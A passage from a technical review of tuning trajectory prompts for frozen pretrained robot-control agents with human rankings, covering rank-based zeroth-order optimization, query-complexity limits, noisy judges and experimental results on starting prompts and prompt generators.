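| Picks the best of 15 | 15 | 14 | 18% |
| Ranks the top 3 of 15 | 15 | 39 | 25% |
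| Names the best 4 and the worst 4 of 15, in no order | 15 | 72 | 31% |
| Ranks all 15 | 15 | 105 | 34% |
| Ranks all 10 | 10 | 45 | 27% |
| Picks the best of 100 | 100 | 99 | 25% |

Users can sort fifteen rollouts into good, middling and bad instead of ranking them fully, with little loss. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms on Smooth Functions* (Ye, 2025) provides theory for a similar scheme, which moves the prompt towards the best quarter of the candidates and away from the worst quarter. Ye calculates that using both quarters makes progress almost twice as fast as using the best quarter alone, and that equal weights within each quarter do nearly as well as the best possible weights. The number of evaluations is also close to that of methods that use the actual values of f. However, the step size in the proof depends on those values, which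 rankings don't reveal, so in practice it has to be chosen another way.

### How far apart to place the candidates

Lemma 1 favours a small μ, but people cannot rank rollouts that look the same. Take a prompt with a single number x, under which the cheetah runs at speed 1.5 + x. It starts at x = 0, and the user wants a speed of 2. Let the two perturbations be 0.5 and 2. Both raise the speed, so the comparison is only useful if the user prefers the larger. Using the same Bradley-Terry user as before, with σ = 0.2:

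- With μ = 0.01 the speeds are 1.505 and 1.52. The user prefers the faster run with probability 0.52, which is close to a coin toss.
- With μ = 0.1 the speeds are 1.55 and 1.7, and the probability rises to 0.68.
- With μ = 0.5 the speeds are 1.75 and 2.5. The faster run has overshot, so the user prefers the slower one with probability 0.78, and the update makes the cheetah slower still.

The last answer is the most reliable of the three and also the most misleading.

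*When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) measured the same conflict on two classification tasks with slightly noisy scores. Uncertainty about the gradient's direction fell as the candidates' distance from the current point shrank from 1/4 to 1/32. It rose again at 1/128, because the noise had become large compared with the differences between the candidates' scores.

Tang and colleagues advise making μ as small as possible while keeping the candidates distinguishable. They used 0.01 on test functions ranked by a program and 0.1 on images ranked by people. Before collecting any rankings, a user can find a suitable μ by viewing a few pairs of rollouts at different values.

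### Choosing the step size and keeping the best candidate

Rankings reveal the gradient's direction but not its length. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) explains that no method can recover the length from comparisons alone, because multiplying f by any positive number changes the gradient's length but leaves every comparison the same. The estimate g therefore doesn't shrink as the prompt approaches its best value, and updates with a fixed step size η will keep overshooting.

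One remedy is a line search, in which the user chooses the step size. After computing g, the program runs the agent under the current prompt and under prompts reached by steps of different lengths in the direction −g, and the user picks the best. With the settings that Tang and colleagues used on their test functions, the choices were to stay put or to move by 5, 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005 times g. If users pick the current prompt, they also learn that the latest estimate didn't help, which is otherwise hard to notice because nobody can observe f. A line search requires another query and several more rollouts per round. When they trained simulated robots, Tang and colleagues avoided these by setting η equal to μ and shrinking both on a fixed schedule.

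The basic rule also discards the candidates after using them to estimate a direction, even if one of them was excellent. For their image trial, Tang and colleagues instead included the best candidate from the ranking step in the line search, alongside the current prompt and the new steps. The winner becomes the current prompt. If the old prompt wins, the program draws new perturbations around it and averages the new estimate with the earlier ones, which is valid because they all estimate the gradient at the same point.

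With a perfect judge, this version never moves to a worse prompt. But a real agent may behave differently each time it runs, so a poor prompt can win on one lucky rollout and stay in place for several rounds. Running the winner once more before accepting it helps prevent this and adds only one rollout.

### When the user makes mistakes

To simulate an unreliable judge, Tang and colleagues added random noise to the values of f and ranked the candidates by the noisy values. They compared ZO-RankSGD with ZO-SGD, a similar method that uses the noisy values directly. ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as ZO-SGD on a simple bowl-shaped function and better on the Rosenbrock function, a standard hard test shaped like a curved valley. The researchers suspect that mild noise disturbs the candidates' order less than their values.

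They have no theory to support this, since their theorem covers only error-free rankings. They leave noisy rankings to future work, remarking that errors in a ranking are harder to model than errors in a single comparison. The test was also easy, because this kind of noise mostly swaps candidates that are nearly equal, which does little harm. It doesn't represent the errors of a user who stops paying attention after many rounds.

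Theory exists for single comparisons. If every answer is correct with some fixed probability above one half, a program can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, note that the number of queries then grows with the inverse square of the judge's advantage over guessing. A judge who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1 and needs about 16 times as many queries as one who is right 90% of the time, whose advantage is 0.4. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, but a user who mistakes a limp for an unhurried gait will probably make the same mistake next time.

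### The trial with human rankings

Tang and colleagues tested their method, ZO-RankSGD, with human judges on Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text descriptions into pictures. The model starts from random numbers, called the latent embedding, and gradually refines them into an image. Users commonly try several random starts and keep the picture they like best. Tang and colleagues instead kept the model and the text fixed and used ZO-RankSGD to adjust the latent embedding, which had 576 numbers by their count.

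This is close to adapting a frozen agent through a vector prompt. The version of the model's sampling procedure used there added no randomness of its own, so the same numbers always gave the same picture, and small changes to the numbers usually gave similar pictures.

In each round, the user saw six images. On one screen they ranked as many of the best as they wished, and on another they picked a single winner for the line search. The settings were μ = 0.1 and η = 1, and each picture took 10 to 20 rounds. The published examples look better at the end. In one, the fingers and eyes became more accurate, and in another, the missing orange juice from the text prompt appeared. When the image-and-text model CLIP replaced the user as judge for 50 rounds, some of the final pictures were worse than the starting ones.

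The trial shows that a person can complete the procedure in a tolerable number of rounds and end with a picture they prefer. It is weak evidence that the update rule caused the improvement, because the researchers did the ranking themselves, selected the starting images from several random ones, and published examples instead of a success rate. They also didn't measure how often other people preferred the final image to the first.

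There was also no control to test whether picking the best of 120 random images would have done as well as ten to twenty rounds of six, which total 60 to 120 images. With a full ranking of six images in 576 dimensions, only about 8% of each step goes in the ideal direction, even if the objective is linear, so much of the improvement may have come from keeping the best candidate.

Rankings of robot rollouts would also take longer, since a person can judge six pictures at a glance.

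### Other ways to use the same answers

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), one of two well-known alternatives to ZO-RankSGD, also samples a cloud of candidates and uses only their order. It moves the centre of the cloud towards the best candidates, giving higher-ranked ones more weight, and gradually adapts the cloud's shape to search more widely in directions that have produced high-ranked candidates.

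*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) introduces SCOBO, which compares the current point with one perturbed point at a time. Each answer indicates whether that perturbation led uphill. SCOBO then looks for the direction that best agrees with all the answers, assuming that only a few of the d numbers matter much. If so, the number of queries depends mainly on how many numbers matter and grows only logarithmically with d. SCOBO's guarantee requires a convex f but, unlike ZO-RankSGD's, allows for wrong answers.

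Tang and colleagues compared the three methods on their two 100-dimensional functions, with 15 evaluations per round, and ZO-RankSGD did best. Neither function suited SCOBO's assumption, and they switched off the part of SCOBO that relies on it because it made the results worse. They also trained simple controllers, with 18 to 108 adjustable numbers, for three simulated robots. ZO-RankSGD ranked five attempts at a time and clearly beat CMA-ES. It also beat SCOBO when SCOBO had five attempts per round, which allow four comparisons. SCOBO beat ZO-RankSGD when it had eleven attempts, which allow ten independent comparisons, the same number as a ranking of five implies. A ranking therefore provides more information per attempt, but the comparisons it implies are less useful than the same number of independent ones.

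Pan and colleagues found that whether ZO-RankSGD or CMA-ES performs better depends on how the user's effort is divided into rounds. They tested both methods on fitting two regression models, with 6 and 9 parameters. When both methods had at most 16 rounds, ZO-RankSGD's remaining error was about a fifth of CMA-ES's on one task and a third on the other. They then fixed only the number of evaluations, at just under 500 for one task and just under 700 for the other. CMA-ES spread these over 54 and 68 rounds, and its remaining error was less than a thirtieth of ZO-RankSGD's on both tasks.

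A program did the ranking in these tests. ZO-RankSGD's 16 rounds contained 31 and 43 candidates on average, far more than a person could sensibly rank, while CMA-ES needed only 9 or 10 at a time. CMA-ES is at least worth trying if the prompt has fewer than ten numbers and the user is willing to do 50 short rankings. For longer prompts and fewer rounds, the evidence favours ZO-RankSGD.

Pan and colleagues' main contribution is a way to get more information from each ranking by placing candidates in opposite pairs, x + v and x − v. Curvature raises or lowers both members of a pair by about the same amount, so their order depends only on the slope. Comparisons between different pairs normally mix slope and curvature, but some are still usable. Suppose x + v ranks below x + w, while x − v ranks above x − w. Then f must rise more steeply along v than along w, regardless of the curvature. A program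 can collect all such slope comparisons and look for a direction that fits them.

On the two regression tasks, with a limit of 16 rounds, this left 62% and 33% less error than a version of ZO-RankSGD with steps of standardised length. The extra calculation took about 50 milliseconds, too short for a human judge to notice. The gain depends on consistent answers and disappears when curvature outweighs the slope. In a separate test on the classification tasks, a version that used the complete ranking and made no allowance for errors ruled out the true direction in 13 of 256 cases. A version with a suitable error allowance never did, but someone has to set that allowance in advance. Nobody has yet tried the method with human rankings.

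A theoretical result from 2026, by Scheinberg and Xiong, uses only the user's preferences, without assuming a numerical f behind them. In d dimensions, their method finds d − 1 directions in which the user is almost indifferent, then takes the one direction perpendicular to them all. It needs about d · log(d/ε) comparisons for an error of ε, which is close to the theoretical minimum. But it relies on error-free answers about nearly equal candidates, where people are least reliable.

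Richtárik and Mahran show that accelerated methods, which carry information from earlier steps into later ones, can use comparisons. For convex functions, this reduces the number of comparisons from roughly d · A to d · √A, where A measures the accuracy required. At A = 100, that is about a tenth as many. Using majority votes extends the result to judges who err at a known rate. Both counts are proportional to d, which grows with prompt length, so longer prompts still need more comparisons.

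## How far a prompt can move on a small number of rankings

Hu and colleagues remark that large changes to a prompt are hard when ranking queries are few, but they don't derive this. A derivation is possible for the update rule they used. The calculation below is new: it appears neither in their work nor in that of Tang and colleagues. It makes four generous assumptions:

- The objective f is a round bowl, so the user's dissatisfaction depends only on how far the prompt is from a single best prompt.
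- The perturbations are so small that only the slope of f decides the ranking.
- The user ranks without mistakes.
- The program takes a step of the best length in every round.

Most ways of relaxing these assumptions slow the search down, but one can make it much faster.

### Progress per query

In a round bowl, the ideal direction is opposite the gradient and points straight to the best prompt. Each estimate g has a useful part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. The useful part averages 2/√π no matter how many candidates the user ranks, because each pair contributes the same amount on average.

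The sideways part is noise: in each of the other d − 1 directions, g is a weighted sum of random numbers. For a full ranking of m candidates, the squares of the weights 2j − m − 1 add up to m(m² − 1)/3. Dividing by the square of the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, and adding up all the directions gives an average squared length of

(d − 1) · 4(m + 1)/(3m(m − 1)).

The squared cosine of the angle between g and the ideal line is then about

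c² = 1.27/(1.27 + squared length of the sideways part),

where 1.27 is the square of 2/√π. Someone who walks past a target at an angle is closest to it when it lies exactly to one side. At that point the squared distance has fallen by the fraction c². After T rounds, the remaining distance is therefore (1 − c²)^(T/2) times the original one.

The cheetah's trajectory prompt has d = 120 numbers, because it covers five steps and each step in the standard simulator has 17 numbers for the state, 6 for the action and 1 for the return-to-go. With 15 candidates, the sideways part has a squared length of 12.1 and c² is 0.095, so twenty rounds leave 0.905^10, or 37%, of the distance.

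| Each query | Share of a step in the ideal direction | Distance left after 20 queries | Queries to halve the distance | Rollouts to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all 15 | 31% | 37% | 14 | 210 |
| Rank all 6 | 18% | 71% | 41 | 246 |
| Compare 2 | 7% | 95% | 260 | 520 |

Most of the prompt's movement does not bring it closer to the target. With rankings of 15, the best step is 31% as long as the remaining distance but shortens that distance by only 5%.

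Ranking 15 candidates at a time takes about a third as many queries as ranking 6, but it saves only about 15% of the rollouts. With ten-second clips, the user would watch for 35 minutes when ranking 15 at a time, 41 minutes when ranking 6, and 87 minutes when comparing pairs. Sorting 6 clips at a time is far easier than sorting 15.

The number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to d, the number of adjustable numbers in the prompt. Halving the distance takes about 10 comparisons of two candidates when the prompt has five adjustable numbers, and about 260 when it has 120.

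The figure of 260 assumes that the program sets the length of each step before it sees the answer. A perfect line search would reduce it to about 165, because a single pair is sometimes well aligned with the ideal line and sometimes almost useless, and the search would take longer steps when the pair is well aligned. It would reduce the other two figures by about a tenth at most. But a line search needs queries of its own, and without one the program has to guess the best step length, which depends on the unknown distance to the best prompt.

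As *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) explains, replacing f with any increasing function of f does not change a search that uses only rankings. The table therefore applies whether a user dislikes a distant prompt slightly or strongly.

### What no method can beat

A better update rule might help, but the information in the answers limits how much. Suppose we know only that the best prompt lies within a distance D of the current one. In d dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 1/2^d of the volume. A program that always gets within D/2 of the best prompt must therefore distinguish at least 2^d possibilities, which takes at least d bits of information.

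A query with K possible answers provides at most log₂ K bits. Fifteen candidates have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so ranking them provides at most 40.3 bits. Six candidates have 720 possible orders, so ranking them provides at most 9.5 bits, and comparing two provides at most 1 bit. For d = 120, no method can guarantee halving the distance with fewer than 3 rankings of fifteen candidates, 13 rankings of six, or 120 comparisons of two.

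Teytaud and Gelly (2006) proved a general version of this limit in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*. It covers every algorithm that receives one of finitely many possible answers each round, including algorithms that make random choices or remember all their past results. A method that only has to succeed half the time needs just one bit less information.

*Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of argument for smooth, bowl-shaped functions. Any method needs a number of error-free comparisons at least proportional to d · log(1/ε) to come within ε of the best point. Having the user pick the best of m candidates reduces that number only by a factor of log m. Picking the best of 15 gives 3.9 bits, so halving the distance for the 120-number prompt (d = 120) takes at least 31 queries. Picking the best of 100 still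 takes at least 19 queries, and the user would have to watch 1,900 rollouts.

The same paper compares three kinds of answer on functions of 32 numbers. As expected from the number of bits each kind provides, progress per round was fastest with six separate comparisons, slower with a choice of the best of six, and slowest with a single comparison.

Comparing these limits with the table shows that a better method could improve little on the simple rule for pairs, but much more for rankings of fifteen. For pairs, even a perfect method would leave 89% of the distance after 20 queries, compared with 95% for the simple rule. For rankings of fifteen, the simple rule needs 14 queries and the limit is 3, so the rule evidently leaves much of the information in a long ranking unused. Sorting fifteen candidates into the best four, the worst four and the rest gives at most 18.8 bits, less than half as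 many as a full ranking, but produces an estimate almost as good.

Nobody has shown that a practical method can get close to the limit for long rankings. Teytaud and Gelly prove that using full rankings can beat just selecting the best candidates, but their most dramatic example uses a function and an algorithm invented for the proof, which they describe as of theoretical interest only.

A common, simpler search changes the prompt at random and keeps the new version if the user prefers it. According to *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022), each comparison in this search reduces the logarithm of the distance by at most 1/d on average, whatever the objective, where d is the count of numbers in the prompt. Halving the distance for a prompt of 120 numbers would therefore take at least about 83 comparisons. Counting bits gives a stricter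 minimum of 120, but 20 comparisons are far too few by either limit.

All of this assumes that the program has no prior information about which direction is promising. Such information reduces the number of bits the user has to supply. If one of the prompts for the 35 training speeds were known to be good enough, identifying it would take only 5.1 bits.

### Ranking mistakes

If the user gets each comparison wrong with the same probability, however different the candidates are, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of how far the user's accuracy exceeds 50%, as with majority votes. For the 120-number prompt, halving the distance takes about 260 comparisons if every answer is right, 410 if 10% are wrong, and 6,500 if 40% are wrong.

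People are more likely to err when candidates are nearly equal, which changes the problem more fundamentally. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied comparisons whose reliability depends on the difference in f. If the user's advantage over guessing stays constant, their lower bound on the remaining error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons T. If the advantage shrinks in proportion to the difference, as it does for nearly equal candidates in the Bradley-Terry model, the bound falls only as

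√(d/T).

In a bowl where f is the squared distance from the best prompt, halving the distance reduces f to a quarter. At this slower rate, each halving takes 16 times as many comparisons as the one before. If the program places its candidates closer together as it approaches the best prompt, so that all the distances halve, the differences in f shrink to a quarter, and so does the user's advantage over guessing. By the same inverse-square rule, the program then needs 16 times as many answers.

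Asking for scores instead would not solve this problem. Jamieson and colleagues prove that random errors in numerical scores impose the same √(1/T) rate, and they give a comparison method that matches that rate except in its dependence on d. The method adjusts one number at a time by repeatedly narrowing an interval, and repeats each question until the answer is clear.

Placing the candidates farther apart may avoid the limit. The proof confines all candidates to a region that shrinks as the budget grows, so it doesn't cover a method that keeps comparing widely separated ones. *Evolution Strategies with Additive Noise* proves a similar limit for a wide family of searches, but also only for those that don't make large random changes. Comparing two distant candidates on opposite sides of the current prompt would give a clear answer about which way to move. That answer would be correct if the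 objective were shaped like a perfectly symmetrical bowl, but could be wrong if the bowl were lopsided.

This kind of mistake affects the first few rounds least, because the candidates still differ a lot. A user with 20 queries can expect the table to be most accurate while the prompt is still poor, and can expect further rankings to help very little once the candidates are hard to tell apart.

### Uneven curvature

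A real objective will be steeper in some directions than in others. For example, if f = 100a² + b² and the prompt starts at a = 1 and b = 1, the gradient is (200, 2), which points almost entirely along a. A step that brings a to its optimum of 0 reduces b by only 1%. Even with exact gradients, halving b would take 69 rounds at this step size, and a much larger step size would overshoot in a.

The condition number is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least, here 100. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) cites an earlier result for the search that keeps the better of two candidates. On one particular uneven bowl, its progress per comparison is at most on the order of 1/(d × condition number). A condition number of 10 could therefore make the search ten times slower.

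But the user may not care about the slow directions. In the example, correcting only a removes 99% of the dissatisfaction, although the prompt is still a distance of 1 from the best one. In the extreme case, f depends on only five of the 120 numbers, or on five combinations of them. Noise in the other 115 directions then does no harm, and the program needs about 10 comparisons instead of 260 to halve the distance along the five that matter. The simple rule benefits without knowing which five they are, though knowing would help a program choose its candidates.

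The available evidence is weak, but it suggests that longer prompts do not consistently benefit less from tuning. Hu and colleagues tuned trajectory prompts of 2, 5 and 10 steps, which contain 48, 120 and 240 numbers in the cheetah tasks. If all the numbers mattered equally, 20 full rankings of 15 candidates would leave 9%, 37% and 60% of the distance to the best prompt, so longer prompts should benefit much less. In the speed task, tuning improved scores by 3.9, 4.0 and 1.8 points. In the direction task, the improvement grew with prompt length, from 4.3 to 6.9 to 11.0 points. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

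Perhaps only a few combinations of the prompt's numbers mattered. The prompts may also have hardly moved. The published settings list a learning rate of 0.0001 without saying whether it applies to the prompt. If it does, each update moves a 120-number prompt by about 0.0004, and 200 updates in exactly the same direction would move it by only 0.07, while a prompt whose entries are typically around 1 in size has a length of about 11. But the researchers' heat maps show marked differences between the original and tuned prompts in some dimensions, which suggests the actual steps were larger.

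### Flat regions

If the cheetah falls over immediately under every candidate prompt, the user can still rank the fifteen falls, but the ranking doesn't indicate which prompt is closer to a good one. The useful part of the estimate is then zero, however many such rankings the user gives, and the prompt moves at random. A random walk takes four times as many rounds to cover twice the distance, and in 120 dimensions it is very unlikely to move towards the better region.

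The comparison method of Jamieson and colleagues compares three equally spaced points on a line. On a bowl-shaped function with at least some minimum curvature, the three points can't all be equally good, so at least one comparison has a clear answer. If rollouts from three such points look equally bad to a user, either the points are too close together or the region is flat. Spacing them more widely shows which is true.

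When the prompt is in a flat region, wide random sampling is a better use of rollouts than small steps. If 1% of the prompts in some range keep the cheetah standing, 15 random rollouts have a 14% chance of including one, and 300 have a 95% chance. The user can see whether the cheetah is still standing without ranking any rollouts.

Random sampling works only if good prompts are reasonably common in the range. If the good region is half as wide as the range in every dimension, it fills 1/32 of the range for a prompt of five numbers, but only about one part in 10³⁶ for a prompt of 120 numbers. Sampling 120 numbers at random therefore depends on most of them being unimportant.

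### Several local optima

A real objective may have several low points, unlike the bowl in the calculation, which has only one. Suppose the agent has learned a shuffling gait and a bounding gait, and prompts halfway between them average the two and make it stumble. A search that starts near the shuffling gait will find the best version of that gait and stay there, because every small change towards bounding makes the agent move worse, and a perfectly consistent user will rank those changes last.

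Here the search is limited by which prompts it shows the user, not by the number of bits it needs. If the program has one prompt from each of eight such valleys, identifying the right one takes only 3 bits, and a user can pick the most promising of eight rollouts in a single query. But a local search never shows rollouts from the other seven valleys, so no number of its rankings can supply those 3 bits. The most promising starting prompt may not lie in the deepest valley, so it is safer to keep two or three starting prompts for a few rounds. Adding a starting prompt can help more than another round of small changes.

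### Straying from the pretraining data

The table shows only the prompt's distance from the best prompt, not the path it takes. In the idealised bowl, when that distance has halved, the prompt has moved 75% of the way along the straight line to the best prompt and drifted sideways by 43% of the original distance. These percentages are the same for pairs and for long rankings, because a program with noisier estimates takes more, smaller steps.

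Random sideways movement does no extra harm in a round bowl, but it may matter for a pretrained agent because it can turn a recorded trajectory into one that the robot could never have produced. The theory that treats prompts as evidence about a task does not reliably predict what the agent will do with a prompt so unlike its pretraining data.

Even the candidates can be some distance from the data. With μ = 0.1, each number changes by only about 0.1, but a candidate with 120 numbers lies about 1.1 from the current prompt. Hu and colleagues chose random perturbations of the prompt's elements to avoid what they call "catastrophic deviations".

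If behaviour breaks down abruptly beyond some distance, the program has to take steps shorter than the best length in the calculation. At half the best length, each round achieves only three quarters of the possible reduction in squared distance, so halving the distance with rankings of 15 candidates takes about 19 rounds instead of 14. At a tenth of the best length, it takes about 76. A program limited to 20 rankings can therefore use steps of half the best length and still halve the distance, but it can't make them much shorter than that.

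### Distance in numbers and change in behaviour

A large change in behaviour doesn't always need a large change in the prompt. Consider an idealised agent that trained only on running at speeds 1 and 3, equally often. Its prompt has five steps, each showing the same speed v, and the agent treats each as a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of speed 3 are

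e^(40(v − 2)).

Changing v from 1.95 to 2.05 raises the probability of the faster task from 12% to 88%. The larger change from 1 to 1.5 has practically no effect, because the odds are still far below one in a million.

A few rankings may therefore change the agent's behavior dramatically if the starting prompt is near such a boundary. However, the behavior can change abruptly there, while the update rule relies on a smooth slope. Farther from the boundary, the same agent runs at speed 1 with every candidate prompt.

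How much a number in the prompt changes is also a poor guide to whether it matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that their heat maps help identify which numbers are critical for performance. But the update rule also moves numbers that have no effect on behaviour, since the rankings don't constrain them. A better test would be to restore the original values of a few numbers at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

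Users can measure how the agent's behaviour changes with distance from the starting prompt before using any ranking queries. The program runs the agent with random prompt changes of several sizes and records simple quantities such as speed, height and falls. If changes of 0.1 per number produce a wide range of speeds, 20 rankings may be enough to alter the behaviour substantially. If the behaviour stays the same until the changes are large enough to make the robot fall, the search needs a different starting prompt or a different set of numbers to adjust.

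## Choosing the starting prompt

A search that covers only part of the distance to the best prompt should start as close to it as possible. Hu and colleagues' comparison of good and bad starting prompts is still the most direct evidence on the subject.

### The experiments behind the remark

Hu and colleagues used four families of simulated tasks. In the first, the cheetah had to run at a target speed. In the second, it had to run as fast as possible, either forwards or backwards. In the third, the ant, a four-legged robot, had to run in one of 50 directions, and in the fourth, a robot arm had to move its hand to a given point. The forwards-or-backwards family used the same two tasks for training and testing. In each of the other three, the agent trained on most of the tasks, and the researchers tuned prompts for five it had not seen.

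Each search in the main comparison started from a five-step prompt and used ZO-RankSGD with full rankings of 15 candidates.

In place of a person, the program used one of two computed scores, which treat human preference as the wish for a high reward:

- The offline loss needs recordings of the target task. The program shows the agent parts of these recordings and measures the squared difference between the actions it predicts under a candidate prompt and the recorded ones.
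- The online reward needs a simulator. The program runs the agent under each candidate and adds up the reward.

A person could watch the rollouts and judge them in place of the online reward, but could not replace the offline loss, because nobody can judge small errors in joint forces by eye.

The published settings can be read as allowing either 20 queries in all or one ranking at every step, which would make 160 queries for the offline version and 200 for the online one. They also omit the perturbation scale μ, so it is unclear whether a person could have told the 15 candidates apart.

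### How much the tuning added

Higher scores are better in every row of the table, and the ± figures show the spread over three random seeds.

| Task | Untuned prompt | Tuned, offline loss | Tuned, online reward | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, direction | 934.6 ± 4.4 | 941.5 ± 3.2 | 940.8 ± 2.3 | 936.9 ± 4.8 |
| Cheetah, speed | −43.5 ± 3.4 | −39.5 ± 3.7 | −39.5 ± 3.3 | −40.1 ± 3.8 |
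| Ant, direction | 420.2 ± 5.1 | 427.9 ± 4.3 | 426.2 ± 4.7 | 425.2 ± 8.6 |
| Arm, reaching | 469.8 ± 29.9 | 472.5 ± 29.0 | 472.2 ± 29.3 | 478.1 ± 27.8 |
| Average | 445.3 | 450.3 | 449.9 | 450.0 |

Tuning improved the score in all four families, which is mildly encouraging, but the gains are small. In the reaching task, the gain of 2.7 points is less than a tenth of the spread between seeds. The average also mixes scores on very different scales, so the 0.3-point lead over retraining means nothing. (The four offline scores actually average 450.6.)

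Prompt tuning looks weaker against retraining in the follow-up, *Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The follow-up attributes the 450.0 to brief retraining on a small amount of data, although the 2023 paper attributes the same figure to retraining on the full data. Longer retraining on the full data reached 496.6. In the 2023 experiments, prompt tuning's advantage was clearest with 32 to 256 samples from the target task, where it consistently beat retraining.

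The choice of prompt mattered far more than tuning it. According to the 2024 paper, the same kind of agent averaged 45.5 without a prompt, 385.9 with one from a clumsy run and 445.3 with one from an expert run. The expert prompt therefore raised the average by about 400 points, and tuning it added about 5 more.

A clumsy prompt did not lower the score in the two-direction family, presumably because even a clumsy run shows which way the robot should go. It lowered the score from 420.2 to 278.7 in the ant family and from −43.5 to −127.7 in the speed family. These two families contain many similar tasks, so a prompt has to be more precise to identify one.

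A good prompt also can't make up for mediocre pretraining. Hu and colleagues trained agents for three walking and hopping robots on runs from a policy about a third as good as an expert, then prompted them with expert runs. The agents averaged 62.0 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. Tuning the prompt raised this only to 63.1, and retraining on a little expert data only to 63.2.

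### Expert, medium and random starts

Hu and colleagues compared starting prompts on the speed task, using runs recorded while an earlier learning program was being trained. They took the last 256 runs as expert data, the middle 256 as medium and the first 256 as random. They then tuned prompts from each set with the offline loss, computing that loss on each of the three sets in turn.

Expert and medium starting prompts ended between −41.2 and −42.9, and random ones between −49.9 and −50.4. The quality of the data used for the loss made almost no difference, but it mattered a good deal when retraining the weights, where results ranged from −42.6 to −61.4.

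The 2023 paper's tables have no scores from before tuning, so they don't show how much each start improved. The 2024 paper supplies two of the missing scores, but it lists the 2023 paper's random-start results under medium starts and gives new, much lower figures for random starts.

| Starting prompt | Score after tuning, 2023 paper | Score after tuning, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −41.2 to −42.1 | −41.2 to −42.1 |
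| Medium | −42.1 to −42.9 | −49.9 to −50.4 |
| Random | −49.9 to −50.4 | −89.2 to −90.4 |

Neither paper explains the change. In both versions the random starting prompt ends up worst, but the versions differ greatly on how far tuning can improve a prompt. An untuned random prompt scored −127.7 and an untuned expert prompt −43.5. Tuning closed 92% of that gap if it brought the random prompt to −50, but only 45% if it brought the prompt to −90.

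The choice of data for the loss mattered surprisingly little, given that a loss computed on clumsy runs favours prompts that help the agent predict clumsy actions and so could spoil an expert prompt. Perhaps the expert prompts hardly changed. Or the history shown to the agent may already indicate how skilled the run is, so that the loss mainly measures whether the prompt identifies the right speed, and even clumsy data is enough for that. The large improvement from random starts favours the second explanation.

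### Was the budget the cause?

The experiment supports the conclusion that a poor starting prompt leads to a worse result after the same amount of tuning. It doesn't show that the random starts did worse because they had too few queries. Tuning may have reached a local optimum or a flat region, or the steps may have been too small. Hu and colleagues describe the tuning curves as rising early and then improving steadily, which is compatible with any of these explanations.

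Continuing the search from the same random starts with ten times as many rankings would test whether it had too few queries. If it levelled off at −50 instead of eventually catching up with the expert starts, the problem would be something else. Hu and colleagues didn't publish such a test, and they compared the starts in only one family of tasks.

Later work makes one explanation less likely, that −39.5 was close to the best score any five-step prompt could get. Prompt Diffuser, the method introduced in the 2024 paper, found a five-step prompt that scored −35.3 with the same pretrained agent, so the ranking-based search had missed a better prompt.

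### Generating a prompt from noise

Prompt Diffuser generates a new prompt rather than adjusting an existing one. It uses a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion, but trained on trajectory prompts instead of pictures. The user specifies the return-to-go and the time steps, and the model fills in matching states, actions and rewards over 100 denoising steps.

The model trains first on prompts from the pretraining tasks and then on a few from the target task. Imitating these examples would only produce prompts of similar quality, so the model also learns to generate prompts that help the frozen agent predict the recorded actions correctly. If this second objective conflicts with imitation, the program removes the conflicting part of the second objective. This keeps the prompts realistic while making them more useful.

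Prompt Diffuser averaged 474.4 across the four families, against 450.3 for ranking-based tuning. Most of the difference comes from the reaching task, where it scored 555.7 against 472.5. In the test of starting prompts, all nine combinations of prompt and data quality ended between −32.5 and −34.4, so the result practically no longer depended on the starting prompt.

Replacing the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, a simpler generator, lowered the average to 443.7, slightly worse than an expert prompt without tuning. Longer prompts didn't help either. In the speed task, a 40-step prompt scored −45.3, compared with −35.3 for a five-step prompt.

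A generator can also supply the starting prompt when nobody has a recording of the target task. An ant agent trained on eight directions and tested on three outside that range scored 52.7 without a prompt and 329.2 with a generated one. A real demonstration gave 526.0 even before tuning, so it is still the better choice when one is available.

These results do not show what a person could achieve with rankings, because Prompt Diffuser learns from recorded actions and needs access to the agent's weights to calculate gradients. It also has about 170,000 adjustable numbers of its own, compared with about 240 in the prompt. For a user with few queries, it is most promising as a source of varied, realistic candidates for the first ranking, but the researchers did not test this.

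### Selecting recordings instead of altering them

If several demonstrations are available, a program can search them for the best excerpt without changing the numbers in it. Xu and colleagues drew their excerpts at random, so some prompts were bound to be less informative than others. *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits* (Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which each option has an unknown average payoff and a player has to divide a limited number of tries between exploring new options and using the best one so far.

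Ten recordings of 200 steps contain 1,960 five-step excerpts, so a prompt made of two excerpts has about 3.8 million possible combinations. To avoid comparing whole combinations, Rietz and colleagues train a small network for each position in the prompt to predict the total reward from the excerpt in that position. In each round, the program fills each position with a promising excerpt, runs the agent and updates the networks with the result. With two positions, this takes only 3,920 predictions per round.

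This shortcut assumes that excerpts contribute to the score almost independently. If their interaction never changes the score by more than ε, ignoring it lowers the score by at most 2ε per round on average. The assumption seems reasonable for this kind of agent. In a simple task where a point moves to a hidden goal, Rietz and colleagues built prompts with one informative excerpt and one or more uninformative ones. The agent scored 6.27 with the full prompt, 5.88 when it could use only the informative excerpt, and −34.06 when it could use only the others.

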